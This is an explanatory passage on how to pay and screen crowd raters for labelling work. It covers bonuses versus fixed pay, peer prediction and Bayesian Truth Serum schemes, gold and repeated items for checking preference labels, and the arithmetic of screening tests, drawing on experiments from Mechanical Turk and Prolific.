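The proofreading experiment also tested higher fixed pay. After accepting the job, some raters learned that they would receive an extra dollar however well they did. They found 1.3 more typos than raters paid only the basic 50 cents, the same improvement as with a performance bonus. The performance bonus cost less because not everyone earned it: average pay was $0.97 per rater, compared with $1.50 for raters given the guaranteed dollar.

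Gratitude for a pleasant surprise doesn't seem to explain why raters work harder for a guaranteed extra dollar. In the picture task, Ho and colleagues told some raters about the full $1.50 from the start and surprised others with the extra dollar. The two groups did about equally well.

Ho and colleagues' preferred explanation is that raters never assumed they would receive the basic payment. On Mechanical Turk, a requester could reject work, which left the rater unpaid and damaged the approval rating that helped them get other jobs. To test this explanation, they promised to pay some of the proofreaders if they found at least one typo, and put one in the first few lines. With no bonus on offer, these raters found 1.5 fewer typos than raters without the promise.

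Ho and colleagues express this in a simple model. A rater chooses the quality of work, *q*, that maximises

**U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)**

where *p* is the base payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*q*) is the cost to the rater of working to that quality, mainly in time and effort. The two probabilities are the rater's own guesses about how likely work of that quality is to earn each payment.

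Suppose, using invented figures, that careful work costs a rater an extra 30 cents' worth of effort. She thinks it would raise her chance of getting the base payment from 80% to 95%. Her extra expected pay for being careful then depends on the offer:

| Offer | Her chance of the bonus: careless, careful | Extra expected pay for careful work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents, guaranteed | No bonus | 0 cents |
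| 50 cents, not guaranteed | No bonus | 7.5 cents |
| $1.50, not guaranteed | No bonus | 22.5 cents |
| 50 cents, not guaranteed, plus 5 cents for good work | 20%, 70% | 10 cents |
| 50 cents, not guaranteed, plus $1 for good work | 20%, 70% | 57.5 cents |
| 50 cents, not guaranteed, plus $1 for perfect work | 0%, 5% | 12.5 cents |

Only the $1 bonus for good work makes extra care worthwhile for her. Another rater, who counts the extra effort as a loss of only 20 cents, would also be careful for a flat $1.50, which is how higher fixed pay can improve the average. If extra care changed neither probability, as may have been the case for the accented speech, no offer in the table would make it worthwhile.

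The model may also explain why Mason and Watts found no such improvement. Ho and colleagues think that raters in the earlier experiments either had tasks easy enough to do well at any pay rate, or knew from the instructions what counted as acceptable. Their own proofreaders had to guess how many typos they needed to find, and guessed more cautiously when more money was at stake.

This benefit of higher fixed pay depends on raters' fear of having their work rejected, so it may not carry over from Mechanical Turk to a firm that pays its raters by the hour. Relying on that fear is also uncomfortable for a requester, because raters go unpaid when the requester rejects good work by mistake.

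### How big should the bonus be, and what should earn it?

Ho and colleagues tried bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and $1 for proofreading. The 5-cent bonus had little or no effect. Across the whole range, raters found an average of 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar offered, with diminishing returns.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial schemes on Mechanical Turk, using questions about the content of a website. Most of the schemes had weak effects on accuracy, and only two produced better answers. The small size of the performance bonuses may explain this. They were 3 cents on top of a 30-cent payment, the same proportion as the 5-cent bonus that failed to motivate proofreaders.

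By contrast, even the smallest bonus in Yin and colleagues' study was four times the base payment, which may have been enough to get raters to do their best. If so, a bonus has to be large enough for raters to care about, but making it much larger adds little.

The standard for earning the bonus seems to matter less, as long as it is achievable. Proofreaders found 1.1 more typos than the control group when they had to match 25% of what other raters found, and 1.2 more when they had to match 75%, though the 25% result was not statistically significant by the conventional threshold. When they had to match 100%, they did not do significantly better than with no bonus, possibly because some of them gave up.

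The wording of the target had a surprisingly large effect. Each article contained 20 typos, so finding 25% of the typos others had found meant finding five at most. But raters who had to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer typos than raters who had to reach 25%. Raters in the 25% group didn't know how many typos there were, and may have aimed high to be safe. A requester could get the same effect by checking answers against gold items without revealing which items those are.

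In a talk on managing raters, Ipeirotis (2011) pointed out that any single cut-off gives good raters no reason to exceed it, and gives raters who fall just short nothing for work that is still useful. He proposed paying in proportion to quality instead. His quality score compares a rater's expected errors with those of someone who labels at random, so random clicking scores 0 and perfect work scores 1. In his example with four possible labels, the expected error is 0.75 after an answer from a random clicker and 0.0198 after one from a good rater, so the good rater scores 0.97.

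### Paying for accuracy about political news

Raters may mislabel political news because they prefer one answer, rather than because they are lazy. In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) showed 16 headlines, half of them true, to 462 Americans on Prolific. Half the participants could earn up to $1 depending on how many headlines they judged correctly. They got an average of 11.01 right, compared with 10.43 for those without the bonus.

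The bonus had a larger effect on partisan bias, reducing it by 31%. Rathje and colleagues measured this bias as the number of believed headlines that suited a person's own party minus the number that suited the other party. In the error model, liberals and conservatives have different group offsets, and the bonus moved these offsets closer together.

Almost all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party. Participants believed 38% of these without a bonus and 52% with one. The bonus did not significantly change how often they believed false headlines, either in this experiment or in a second one with 998 people. A bonus would therefore do more to stop raters from rejecting accurate stories than to help them catch false ones.

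Some of the benefit may be available without paying for it. In another experiment, with 983 people, participants with no incentive believed 35% of the true headlines that suited the other party, while those who could earn the bonus believed 49%. A third group got no bonus but read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods harms one's reputation, and were told they would get feedback on their accuracy. They believed 44%, so the text and the promise of feedback had nearly two-thirds of the bonus's effect.

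Rathje and colleagues included this group partly to check that people offered a bonus weren't just reporting what they thought fact-checkers would say. The result makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people expecting feedback might also try to anticipate the official answer. A requester who wants labels that match the fact-checkers' may not mind if workers do this.

A much larger bonus doesn't seem to remove the partisan bias that remains with a small one. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) summarised 20 politically charged findings from academic journals that most people were unlikely to know about, and reversed half of them to make them false. On Mechanical Turk, 350 people judged the statements for either a flat fee or a fee plus 10 cents for each right answer and minus 10 cents for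 each wrong one. The incentive reduced partisan bias by 33.5%. On Prolific, with 402 people and $1.50 added or deducted per answer, it reduced the bias by only 21.6%.

The reductions are close to the 31% and 27% in Rathje and colleagues' first two experiments, which used published headlines, so familiarity may matter less than Stein and colleagues thought. They expected incentives to have little effect on unfamiliar claims, because people can't report a truth they don't know. In a further experiment, people could avoid risk by rating a statement false, which neither earned nor lost them money. Substantial bias remained even when they lost three times as much for wrongly accepting a statement as they earned for correctly accepting one. Most of the bias therefore seems to be sincere, and paying people to report their beliefs honestly won't correct mistaken beliefs.

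### What extra attention costs

A bonus can improve labels and still be a poor use of money. *Attention and Social Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2026) reports an experiment, run on Prolific in early 2025, that shows how expensive buying workers' attention can be. The 600 participants looked at grids of 225 balls and judged whether most were orange or purple. The split was always 115 to 110, so anyone who counted carefully could get the right answer.

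Half the participants earned 5 cents for each correct guess and the other half earned $1.25. Accuracy was 63% at the low rate and 69% at the high rate, and the higher-paid group spent about 12 seconds longer on each grid. Leading chatbots struggled with the task at the time, so the difference probably reflects human attention rather than chatbot use.

Each person judged 20 grids. Bonuses came to about $17.20 per person at the high rate and 63 cents at the low rate. People on the high rate made roughly 1.2 more correct guesses each, so each extra correct guess cost nearly $14. If errors were independent, a majority vote of three people on the low rate would be right 69% of the time, the same as one person on the high rate, for about 9 cents in bonuses per grid instead of 86. The three people would need nearly twice as much working time, so any hourly pay would narrow the gap, but pooling would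 probably still be much cheaper. Pooling does well in this comparison because counting balls involves no specialist knowledge or political loyalty, so there is little shared bias that a vote would fail to remove.

Money can also be spent on improving the codebook. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested instructions and pay in the same experiment and found that clear rules and higher pay both improved raters' performance. In a follow-up article, *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025), they argue that AI developers have an economic reason to invest in both, because better labels can lead to better AI systems. It makes sense to clarify the rules before raising pay, since a bonus can't make up for a vague codebook.

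### Paying raters to match the majority

Requesters can pay for accuracy only if they can measure it. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved performance used objective criteria, such as whether someone had put images in the right order, and that much work in social science has no such standard. Requesters may be tempted to instead pay a bonus to raters whose answers match the majority.

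Basing pay on other raters' answers can improve labels. The two schemes that worked in Shaw and colleagues' experiment were docking raters' pay when they disagreed with others and Bayesian Truth Serum, which also has raters predict how others will answer. Shaw and colleagues measured correct answers, so the schemes improved accuracy and not just agreement. The proofreading bonus also depended on what other raters found. If most raters can find the right answer by looking for it, each rater has the best chance of matching the others by doing the same.

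However, the evidence for docking pay is weak. Shaw and colleagues also tried rewarding agreement, rewarding correct answers and docking pay for incorrect ones, and none of these made a significant difference. They tested fourteen schemes, so one could easily have done well by chance.

The incentive does harm when a rater expects the majority to be wrong. Suppose five people rate the tap-water headline, and one of them notices the insinuation. She thinks each of the other four has a 20% chance of noticing it. She then has an 18% chance of being in the majority if she answers "misleading", compared with 97% if she answers "not misleading". With a 10-cent bonus for matching the majority, answering honestly would cost her about 8 cents on average for this headline.

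She might answer honestly anyway and lose the bonus. In the earlier example of 100 headlines, a bonus for a 90% match would go to the three raters who missed every insinuation but not to the one who identified every misleading headline.

A bonus for matching the majority can also reward people who don't read the comments. When nearly all comments are harmless, someone who clicks "not toxic" every time will usually match the majority. If everyone does this, raw agreement will rise to 100%, and the requester might think the bonus worked.

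Rathje and colleagues' second experiment suggests that paying people to think about what their group would approve of can affect their own judgement. Some participants could earn up to $1 by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like, before judging whether each headline was true. The averages below are out of 16:

| What participants could earn money for | Correct judgements of truth |
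|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Judging truth | 11.0 |
| Predicting their party's approval | 9.8 |
| Both | 10.4 |

Adding the prediction bonus to the accuracy bonus cancelled more than half of the improvement, though the drop from 10.0 to 9.8 was not significant on its own. Participants gave their prediction and their own judgement separately, so this differed from a bonus for matching the majority. With a majority bonus, a rater gives only one answer, and the requester can't tell whether she believes it or expects others to say it.

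## How can raters be paid for honest answers when there is no answer key?

A requester who can check even a few items can pick them at random and base the bonus on them, instead of paying raters for matching the majority. If raters don't know which items will be checked, their best strategy is to do every item as well as they can. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can verify, and advises against using any of them where checking is possible.

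For the "your lot" comment, though, other raters' answers may be the only thing to check against, and a bonus for matching them gives raters a reason to hide minority views. Economists have designed payments that also depend only on raters' answers, but that can let a rater with a minority view earn the most by reporting it honestly.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed paying a rater according to how well her answer predicts another rater's. She only has to give her label. The requester uses it to calculate how likely another rater is to give each label, and pays her more if the other rater's actual label had a high probability.

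Their example is about product reviews, but the figures apply equally well to comments. Suppose half of all comments are mild, and 85% of raters would call each of these harmless. The other half are sharp, and only 45% would call each of those harmless. Overall, 65% of answers are "harmless". A rater who finds a comment toxic has some evidence that it is a sharp one, so the chance that the next rater will call it harmless falls to 54%. If she finds it harmless, the chance rises to 71%.

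Under a simple bonus for matching, the rater who finds the comment toxic should still answer "harmless", because the other rater is more likely than not to say so. Under peer prediction, her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that her answer implied for the other rater's label:

| Her answer | Score if the other rater says "harmless" | Score if the other rater says "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
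| Harmless | log 0.71 = −0.34 | log 0.29 = −1.24 |
| Toxic | log 0.54 = −0.62 | log 0.46 = −0.77 |

If she finds the comment toxic and says so, her score averages −0.69, compared with −0.75 if she pretends to find it harmless. The requester can add a fixed amount to every score so that nobody loses money, and scale up all the scores to make careful reading worthwhile, without changing which answer is best.

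However, honesty is the best strategy only if the other raters are honest too. Suppose they all click "harmless" without reading. Then answering "harmless" scores −0.34 and answering "toxic" scores −0.62, whatever the comment says. No rater can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. In this example it pays better than universal honesty, which averages −0.63.

Miller and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious patterns and choosing the other rater at random after the answers are in, which makes collusion harder. The requester can also fund each rater's score from another rater's pay, so that the group can't earn more in total by colluding. But raters would still save effort if they all agreed to click "harmless" without reading.

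Peer prediction also requires that the requester know the probabilities, usually from past ratings, and that raters know no more about one another than the requester does. The rater who notices the insinuation in the tap-water headline may know that most people miss it. The requester would take her answer of "misleading" as a sign that others will say the same. She knows they probably won't, so she could earn more by answering "not misleading". To address this, Miller and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of knowledge separately. For example, an economist reviewing a proposal could rate it once as an economist and once as she thinks a computer scientist would.

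### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, made the uninformative equilibrium less attractive by using several yes-or-no tasks at once. In a simple version, a rater gains a point if she and another rater agree about the same comment, and loses a point if her answer on a second comment matches the other rater's answer on a third. She doesn't know in advance which comments will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

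With the figures above, honest raters agree 62.5% of the time on the same comment and 54.5% of the time on different comments, so they earn 0.08 points on average. If everyone always clicks "harmless", they agree 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. Everyone clicking "harmless" is still an equilibrium, but it now pays less than honest answers.

The subtraction also protects honest minority answers. If a rater finds a comment toxic, the other rater has only a 46% chance of agreeing, but that is 11 points above the 35% chance of a "toxic" answer on a random comment. Answering "harmless" would match 54% of the time, 11 points below the usual 65%. Krippendorff's alpha likewise counts only agreement beyond chance.

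Raters can still beat this system by all using the same shortcut. Suppose 35% of comments contain a swearword, and every rater marks exactly those comments as toxic. They will agree on every comment and earn 0.455 points on average, more than five times as much as honest raters, without considering what any comment means.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to reward minority views without the requester knowing any probabilities beforehand. He gives high scores to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, even if few people chose them. The procedure has four steps:

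1. Each rater answers the question.
2. Each rater also predicts what share of raters will give each answer.
3. The requester compares the actual share for each answer with the average prediction, and gives everyone who chose that answer the same information score.
4. The requester gives each rater a prediction score for the accuracy of her own predictions, and adds the two scores together.

For a rater who chose answer *k*, the scores are

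**information score = log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)**

**prediction score = Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(pⱼ / x̄ⱼ)**

where *x̄ⱼ* is the share of raters who gave answer *j*, *ȳⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, and *pⱼ* is this rater's own prediction. The sum runs over all the possible answers. A perfect prediction scores 0 and any other prediction scores less. The requester can also give the prediction score more or less weight.

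Suppose 30% of raters call the tap-water headline misleading and 70% do not, but everyone had predicted 20% and 80%. Those who answered "misleading" get an information score of log 1.5, or 0.41. Those who answered "not misleading" get log 0.875, or −0.13. Everyone's prediction score is −0.03, so the minority earns more. A bonus for matching the majority would have gone to the other 70%. "Surprisingly popular" voting also compares actual and predicted shares, but uses them to choose a group's answer.

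Honesty should pay because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the headline misleading will usually expect more people to share that view than someone who doesn't. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common her view is, so her honest answer is the one she expects to be surprisingly common.

This argument assumes a common prior, meaning that raters would all make the same predictions if they had the same information. That assumption may fail for political comments if liberals and conservatives start with different ideas of what other raters are like. The argument also needs a large number of raters. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which, in a very large group, an honest rater expects an information score of 0.19 and a dishonest one expects −0.24. With the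 same beliefs but only three raters, the total expected score is −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying. This is a serious limitation because requesters often buy three to five labels per item.

Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three raters. The requester takes the second rater's prediction, moves it up if the first rater answered "yes" and down if she answered "no", and pays the first rater according to how well the adjusted prediction fits the third rater's answer. In the same three-rater example, the expected information score is 0.79 for an honest answer and 0.66 for a dishonest one, and payments are never negative. Raters still have to make a prediction for every item. *Eliciting health beliefs* (2026) notes that this adds to their mental effort and makes the process less transparent.

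None of these schemes removes the group offset, because they reward honesty and not accuracy.

### Does the truth serum make people more honest?

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports the most favourable large test. In one experiment, 3,854 people on Mechanical Turk flipped a coin five times and earned a cent for each "heads" they reported. Some also read that an algorithm developed at MIT would measure how truthful they were, and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus. Tails made up 43% of reported flips without this message and 47% with it. Honest reporting would give about 50%.

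A similar experiment paid people more for higher dice rolls. Again, those who were told about the algorithm reported more honestly, though they still reported more high rolls than expected from fair dice. In a third experiment, people chose their own payment for a quiz, up to $1, and fewer chose the maximum when the truth serum was in use. This result is harder to interpret because the honest answers are unknown. Frank and colleagues also found that raising pay without the truth serum did not make people more honest.

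Two later studies were registered reports, in which reviewers approve the plan before the researchers collect the data. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) asked 706 people on Prolific how far they agreed with seven statements on philosophical topics such as torture and free will. In an earlier study by Schoenegger, the truth serum had changed the answers to four of these statements. This time it changed none significantly, although one narrowly missed the threshold. The study could have missed small effects, and even a clear change in answers would not have shown that people were being more honest.

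Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, chose statements that people might be embarrassed to agree with, for example that some groups are inferior to others. They expected the 877 participants, also on Prolific, to admit to more such views under the truth serum, but participants admitted to fewer. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 with ordinary pay and about 23 with the truth serum, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Paying some people half their bonus midway, to show that the money was real, made no difference.

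Perhaps people who heard that an algorithm was judging them tried harder to give respectable answers. Neville and Williams also consider a more favourable explanation, that they themselves had misjudged which answers were embarrassing. Agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may be a conventional answer among young, educated participants, and some may have rejected it after more thought. But participants did not take consistently longer over the survey under the truth serum, so there is little evidence that they thought harder.

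### Is it the formula or the announcement?

In these experiments, people were told that honesty would pay but not how the scores were calculated. They could therefore respond to the announcement, the chance of a bonus or the task of predicting others' answers, but they could respond to the formula only if they saw its results.

In the coin experiment, the formula gave people no reason to be honest, because one person's coin flip is not evidence about anyone else's. If everyone reports honestly and predicts half heads and half tails, both answers have an information score of zero. The improvement from 43% to 47% tails must have come from something else, most likely the claim that an algorithm could detect lying. Frank and colleagues say this threat might explain their results when people couldn't see the scores.

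Some people in the dice and quiz experiments saw a running information score beside each option. For single dice rolls, showing the scores brought no significant improvement over the announcement alone, but the totals for five rolls moved closer to what fair dice would produce. In the quiz experiment, many more people chose a payment of 80 cents when they saw the scores. Frank and colleagues take this as a sign of better information, but people could also have picked an option because its score was high.

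Predicting others' answers may itself change how people answer. Schoenegger and Verheyen had one group make a prediction alongside each answer without a bonus, and that group's answers differed significantly from the control group's on one of seven statements. That comparison was not in the original plan, and a different statistical test found no significant difference. Making predictions can't explain Neville and Williams's result, because all their participants did so, including those on ordinary pay.

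The payment formula might matter more in a long labelling job, where raters could learn from their earnings which answers pay. Neville and Williams cite an experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013) in which people became more truthful after feedback on their earnings. But according to Schoenegger and Verheyen, only 27 people took part in the part of that study where nobody explained the payments or asked for honesty.

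Lehmann concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too weak to recommend them, and blames their complexity. He describes a simpler alternative that did well in a study by Karger and colleagues (2021). They gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting what a team of expert forecasters had said. These people were significantly more accurate than people with no incentive, and about as accurate as people paid for being right. Lehmann points out that participants may simply have treated the experts as a stand-in for the truth. The method would still be useful to a requester who can afford an expert panel for some items, but it wouldn't work if raters only had one another to predict.

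### Checking preference labels with gold items

AI developers face the same problem when they buy preference labels. Raters choose the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers use the choices to train language models. Careful raters often disagree, so one who makes an unusual choice may be careless or just have different taste.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing a bonus on gold items for which almost every careful reader should choose the same response. These items should also look like the rest of the work so that raters can't spot them. To find them, the researchers used a reward model, an AI model trained to predict people's preferences, and picked the pairs of responses where its prediction was most confident. In most of the six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90%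 of the most confident tenth of pairs. Experts can then remove any bad items. The researchers recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold items, since raters may learn to recognise a smaller set.

They tested the idea with 90 raters on Prolific. Some jobs contained these gold items, and others contained obvious attention checks common in surveys, such as an instruction to select the first option. The researchers then compared how accurately raters who passed every check and raters who failed at least one labelled the ordinary items. The accuracy gap was larger in the jobs with gold items, so gold items were better at identifying good raters. The experiment doesn't show that a bonus based on gold items makes raters work harder.

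Gold items of this kind also don't check the difficult work. A rater who skims can still see when one response is far better than the other, and guess when the two are close. If the reward model has a common bias, such as favouring long answers, the requester may penalise raters who don't share it.

### Asking the same rater twice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suggest repeating some items and checking whether the rater gives the same answer. In their model, a rater considers a share *η* of items carefully and labels the rest by tossing a coin. The requester wants to estimate *η*. The chance that the rater agrees with an expert is

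**(1 + c̄η) / 2**

where *c̄* measures how strongly the rater and the expert tend to prefer the same response. It is close to 0 when most pairs are close calls. The chance that she agrees with her own earlier answer is

**(1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2**

where *δ* allows for careful people sometimes changing their minds. Repeating items is more informative than using an expert when 1 − *δ* is larger than *c̄*.

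Take pairs on which 60% of careful people, experts included, prefer the first response. Then *c̄* is 0.04. If *δ* is 0.2, the model gives these rates of agreement:

| Share of items the rater considers carefully | Agreement with an expert | Agreement with her own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.0% | 90% |
| 80% | 51.6% | 82% |
| 0% | 50.0% | 50% |

Repeated items easily separate careful raters from people tossing a coin, whereas an expert checking their labels can barely tell them apart. When Liu, Wang and colleagues applied their model to four real datasets, they found that on three of them even an ideal expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to identify careless raters with reasonable confidence. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. Repeated items required fewer checks over a wide range of conditions,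 especially where most pairs were close calls.

These are calculations, not a trial with raters, and they assume that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the first response, or always picks the longer one, will agree with herself every time an item is repeated. The requester can catch the first habit by swapping the order of the responses when repeating an item, but this won't catch the second. A rater who misunderstands the codebook can also be perfectly consistent. Gold items in which the shorter response is clearly better would expose a preference for length, so it makes sense to use both gold items and repeated items.

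Liu, Wang and colleagues also compared a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They calculated how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it observed quality perfectly. Checking four times as many items cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its previous size with steadily rising pay, but only to slightly less than half with a threshold bonus. The threshold bonus improves less because more checks make the result more predictable, so a rater can reduce her effort until she is just above the threshold. This supports Ipeirotis's case for paying in proportion to quality, at least when raters can adjust their effort by small amounts.

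## Which raters should be admitted, and what does screening cost?

A requester can try to exclude careless raters instead of paying them to take more care. Harvey and colleagues report that choosing who should label was by far the biggest decision in managing raters, and that everyone they interviewed had faced it. Requesters can screen people beforehand, using their record or a test, or delete the labels of raters who seem unreliable after the work is done. Either way, requesters have to guess how accurate someone is on items that nobody has checked.

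### What each kind of screen measures

| Screen | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate and experience | Whether earlier requesters accepted the rater's work | Some requesters approve poor work, and others reject good work in bulk |
| Country or language | Probable fluency and local knowledge | Fluent people live elsewhere, and applicants can lie |
| Aptitude or personality test | General ability or habits | An able person may still skim or ignore the codebook |
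| Task-specific test | Accuracy on a few sample items | Luck matters a lot in a short test |
| Hidden gold items | Accuracy during the paid work | The gold items may be easier than the rest |
| Attention checks | Whether the rater is reading the instructions | Careless raters can learn to spot them |
| Time and other behaviour | Whether the rater could have read the item | A rater can leave the page open and do something else |
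| Agreement with other raters | Distance from the majority | The majority may be wrong |

A country filter is a crude substitute for a language test. In *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012), Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling studied 263 Mechanical Turk raters who judged whether pages from books were relevant to a search topic. Region was more strongly related to accuracy than anything else they recorded, and raters in Asia were less accurate than raters in America or Europe. They suggest that some of the raters in Asia lacked the language skills for the task. If so, a short language test would be a better screen, because a country filter also excludes everyone in the region who reads English well.

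In this study, accuracy was significantly related to openness (correlation 0.24) and conscientiousness (0.21), but not to education. Both correlations are too weak to predict much about an individual applicant's accuracy.

When requesters ask people about themselves, some will give whatever answer gets them the job. Wessling, Huber and Netzer, in *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers*, recommend building a standing panel, collecting personal details from its members over time and removing those who misrepresent themselves. A requester can then pick suitable people without revealing what the job requires.

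### The arithmetic of a pass mark

Suppose applicants take a test of ten yes-or-no items and need eight right answers to pass. If a rater has a probability *p* of getting each item right, her chance of passing is

**P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰**

where the three terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten right. A rater who is right 80% of the time passes with probability 0.68, one who is right 60% of the time with probability 0.17, and someone who guesses with probability 0.05. If half the applicants are 80% raters and half are 60% raters, the test raises average accuracy from 70% to 76%. It also turns away more than half of the applicants, including about a third of the better ones.

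The table shows what happens to the same applicants with longer tests:

| Items and pass mark | 80% raters who pass | 60% raters who pass | Average accuracy of those admitted | Applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 68% | 17% | 76% | 58% |
| 16 out of 20 | 63% | 5% | 79% | 66% |
| 15 out of 20 | 80% | 13% | 77% | 54% |
| 40 out of 50 | 58% | 0.2% | 80% | 71% |
| 35 out of 50 | 97% | 10% | 78% | 47% |

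Making the test longer while keeping the pass mark at 80% excludes almost all the weaker raters, but it also fails more of the better ones. The better raters are right 80% of the time, so whether they pass depends on luck, however long the test is. To keep them, the requester has to set the pass mark between the two groups' accuracy rates.

Long tests require many more answers, though. With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, applicants answer about 24 test items for every rater the requester admits. With 35 out of 50, they answer about 94, and the admitted raters are only about two points more accurate.

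A test also helps less when few applicants are capable. If only one applicant in ten is an 80% rater and the others are 60% raters, fewer than a third of those who pass the ten-item test will be 80% raters. Screening raises average accuracy only from 62% to 66%.

These figures hold only if people work as carefully on the job as they did on the test. Requesters can check this by continuing to test during the job, as in gated instruction. A notebook by Su Lab describes a similar arrangement for labelling links between chemicals and diseases. Continued testing catches people who start skimming after the quiz, but it also gives good raters more chances to fail through bad luck. If the requester demands 8 out of 10 on every new batch of ten gold items, a rater who is right 80% of the time has only a 31% chance of passing three batches in a row. Judging raters on their running total, with a pass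 mark below 80%, avoids most of these mistaken dismissals.

The mix of gold items matters too. If eight of the ten test comments are harmless, someone who clicks "not toxic" every time will pass without reading any of them.

### Two searches for good raters

In 2010 the review site Yelp was using Mechanical Turk to check corrections to its business listings, such as a new phone number or category. Yelp engineer Paul W. (2011) reports in *Towards Building a High-Quality Workforce with Mechanical Turk* that only 35.6% of raters passed a basic multiple-choice test. Yelp also tested raters on corrections that experts had already checked, and the raters' accuracy varied widely.

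*AI Defeats the Hivemind* (Mims, 2010) reports a much lower pass rate of 79 out of 4,660 applicants, or 1.7%. It describes this as the result of the multiple-choice test, but the two figures would be consistent if the 79 were the people who also did well on the expert-checked corrections.

Yelp gave each item to three of these 79 raters and took either the majority answer or the answer of the rater with the best record. A simple text classifier that Yelp had trained on 12 million reviews still identified the right business category about a third more often. The raters may not have known what the reviews said about each business, and no hiring test could have fixed that. Paul W. thought people were better suited to other parts of the work, such as verifying phone numbers.

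Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, looked for Mechanical Turk raters who could evaluate summaries of documents. Applicants first studied six qualities of a good summary, such as grammaticality and faithfulness to the original, and then judged three summaries. They could make at most one mistake compared with the researchers' own ratings. They also had to pass an attention check, which told them to ignore the task and select particular answers. Those who passed then had about an hour of work, scoring 40 summaries on how well they captured the most important information.

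| Stage | Raters remaining |
|---|---|
| Started the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Passed the test | 26 |
| Finished the hour of scoring | 12 |
| Finished a later job within a week | 8 |

In the later job, raters compared summaries with a reference summary. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.534 for the eight who finished and 0.080 for 276 raters who had not gone through the selection process.

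Despite this large difference in agreement, it's unclear whether the selected raters were more accurate. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to fairly good. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', so the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't guarantee correctness and may need an additional check for it.

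The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 raters. Eight of them later judged 120 summaries each, so if the requester had no further use for the raters, screening would have added about 54 cents to the cost of each judgement. The added cost per judgement would be much lower for a requester with years of similar work to offer.

One of the 12 raters passed both the test and the attention check but submitted most batches in less time than it usually takes to read the article. Removing this person's scores raised alpha on the hour-long task from 0.396 to 0.454. Experienced raters can also learn to spot attention checks and skim everything else.

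### Why did approval rates stop working?

A rater's approval rate on Mechanical Turk is the share of their submitted work that requesters have accepted. All 200 applicants in Zhang and colleagues' search had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, but 62 failed the attention check.

*Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser et al., 2023) cites observations that admitting only raters with approval ratings above 95% no longer works. In an earlier experiment by Peer and colleagues, summarised in Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data*, raters above that cut-off gave reliable survey answers with or without attention checks. By the time of the 2023 paper, CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit raters, had assessed about 165,000 people on Mechanical Turk and blocked about 65,000.

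One reason is that many requesters approve work they consider poor. Zhang and colleagues rejected no one's work, so even people who failed the attention check could gain another approval. Yelp rarely rejected work either, and Paul W. suspects that many raters saw its tasks as guaranteed income. If most requesters do the same, nearly everyone's approval rate rises towards 100%, and a few rejections separate a rater at 99% from one at 97%.

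Those rejections may also be undeserved. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) reports that some requesters reject work en masse when the results aren't what they expected, which lowers the approval rates of good and bad raters alike. If a rater with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections has a batch of 20 rejected, her approval rate falls to 98%, and she needs another 980 approvals to get back to 99%.

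*Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared 15 combinations of approval rate and experience on Mechanical Turk and found that approval rates were still informative at the top of the range. In one task, raters had to find every mention of two people or things in a document. Fewer than a quarter of raters with approval rates below 99% did this well. In a follow-up with raters who had approval rates of at least 99% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, 60 of 92 did.

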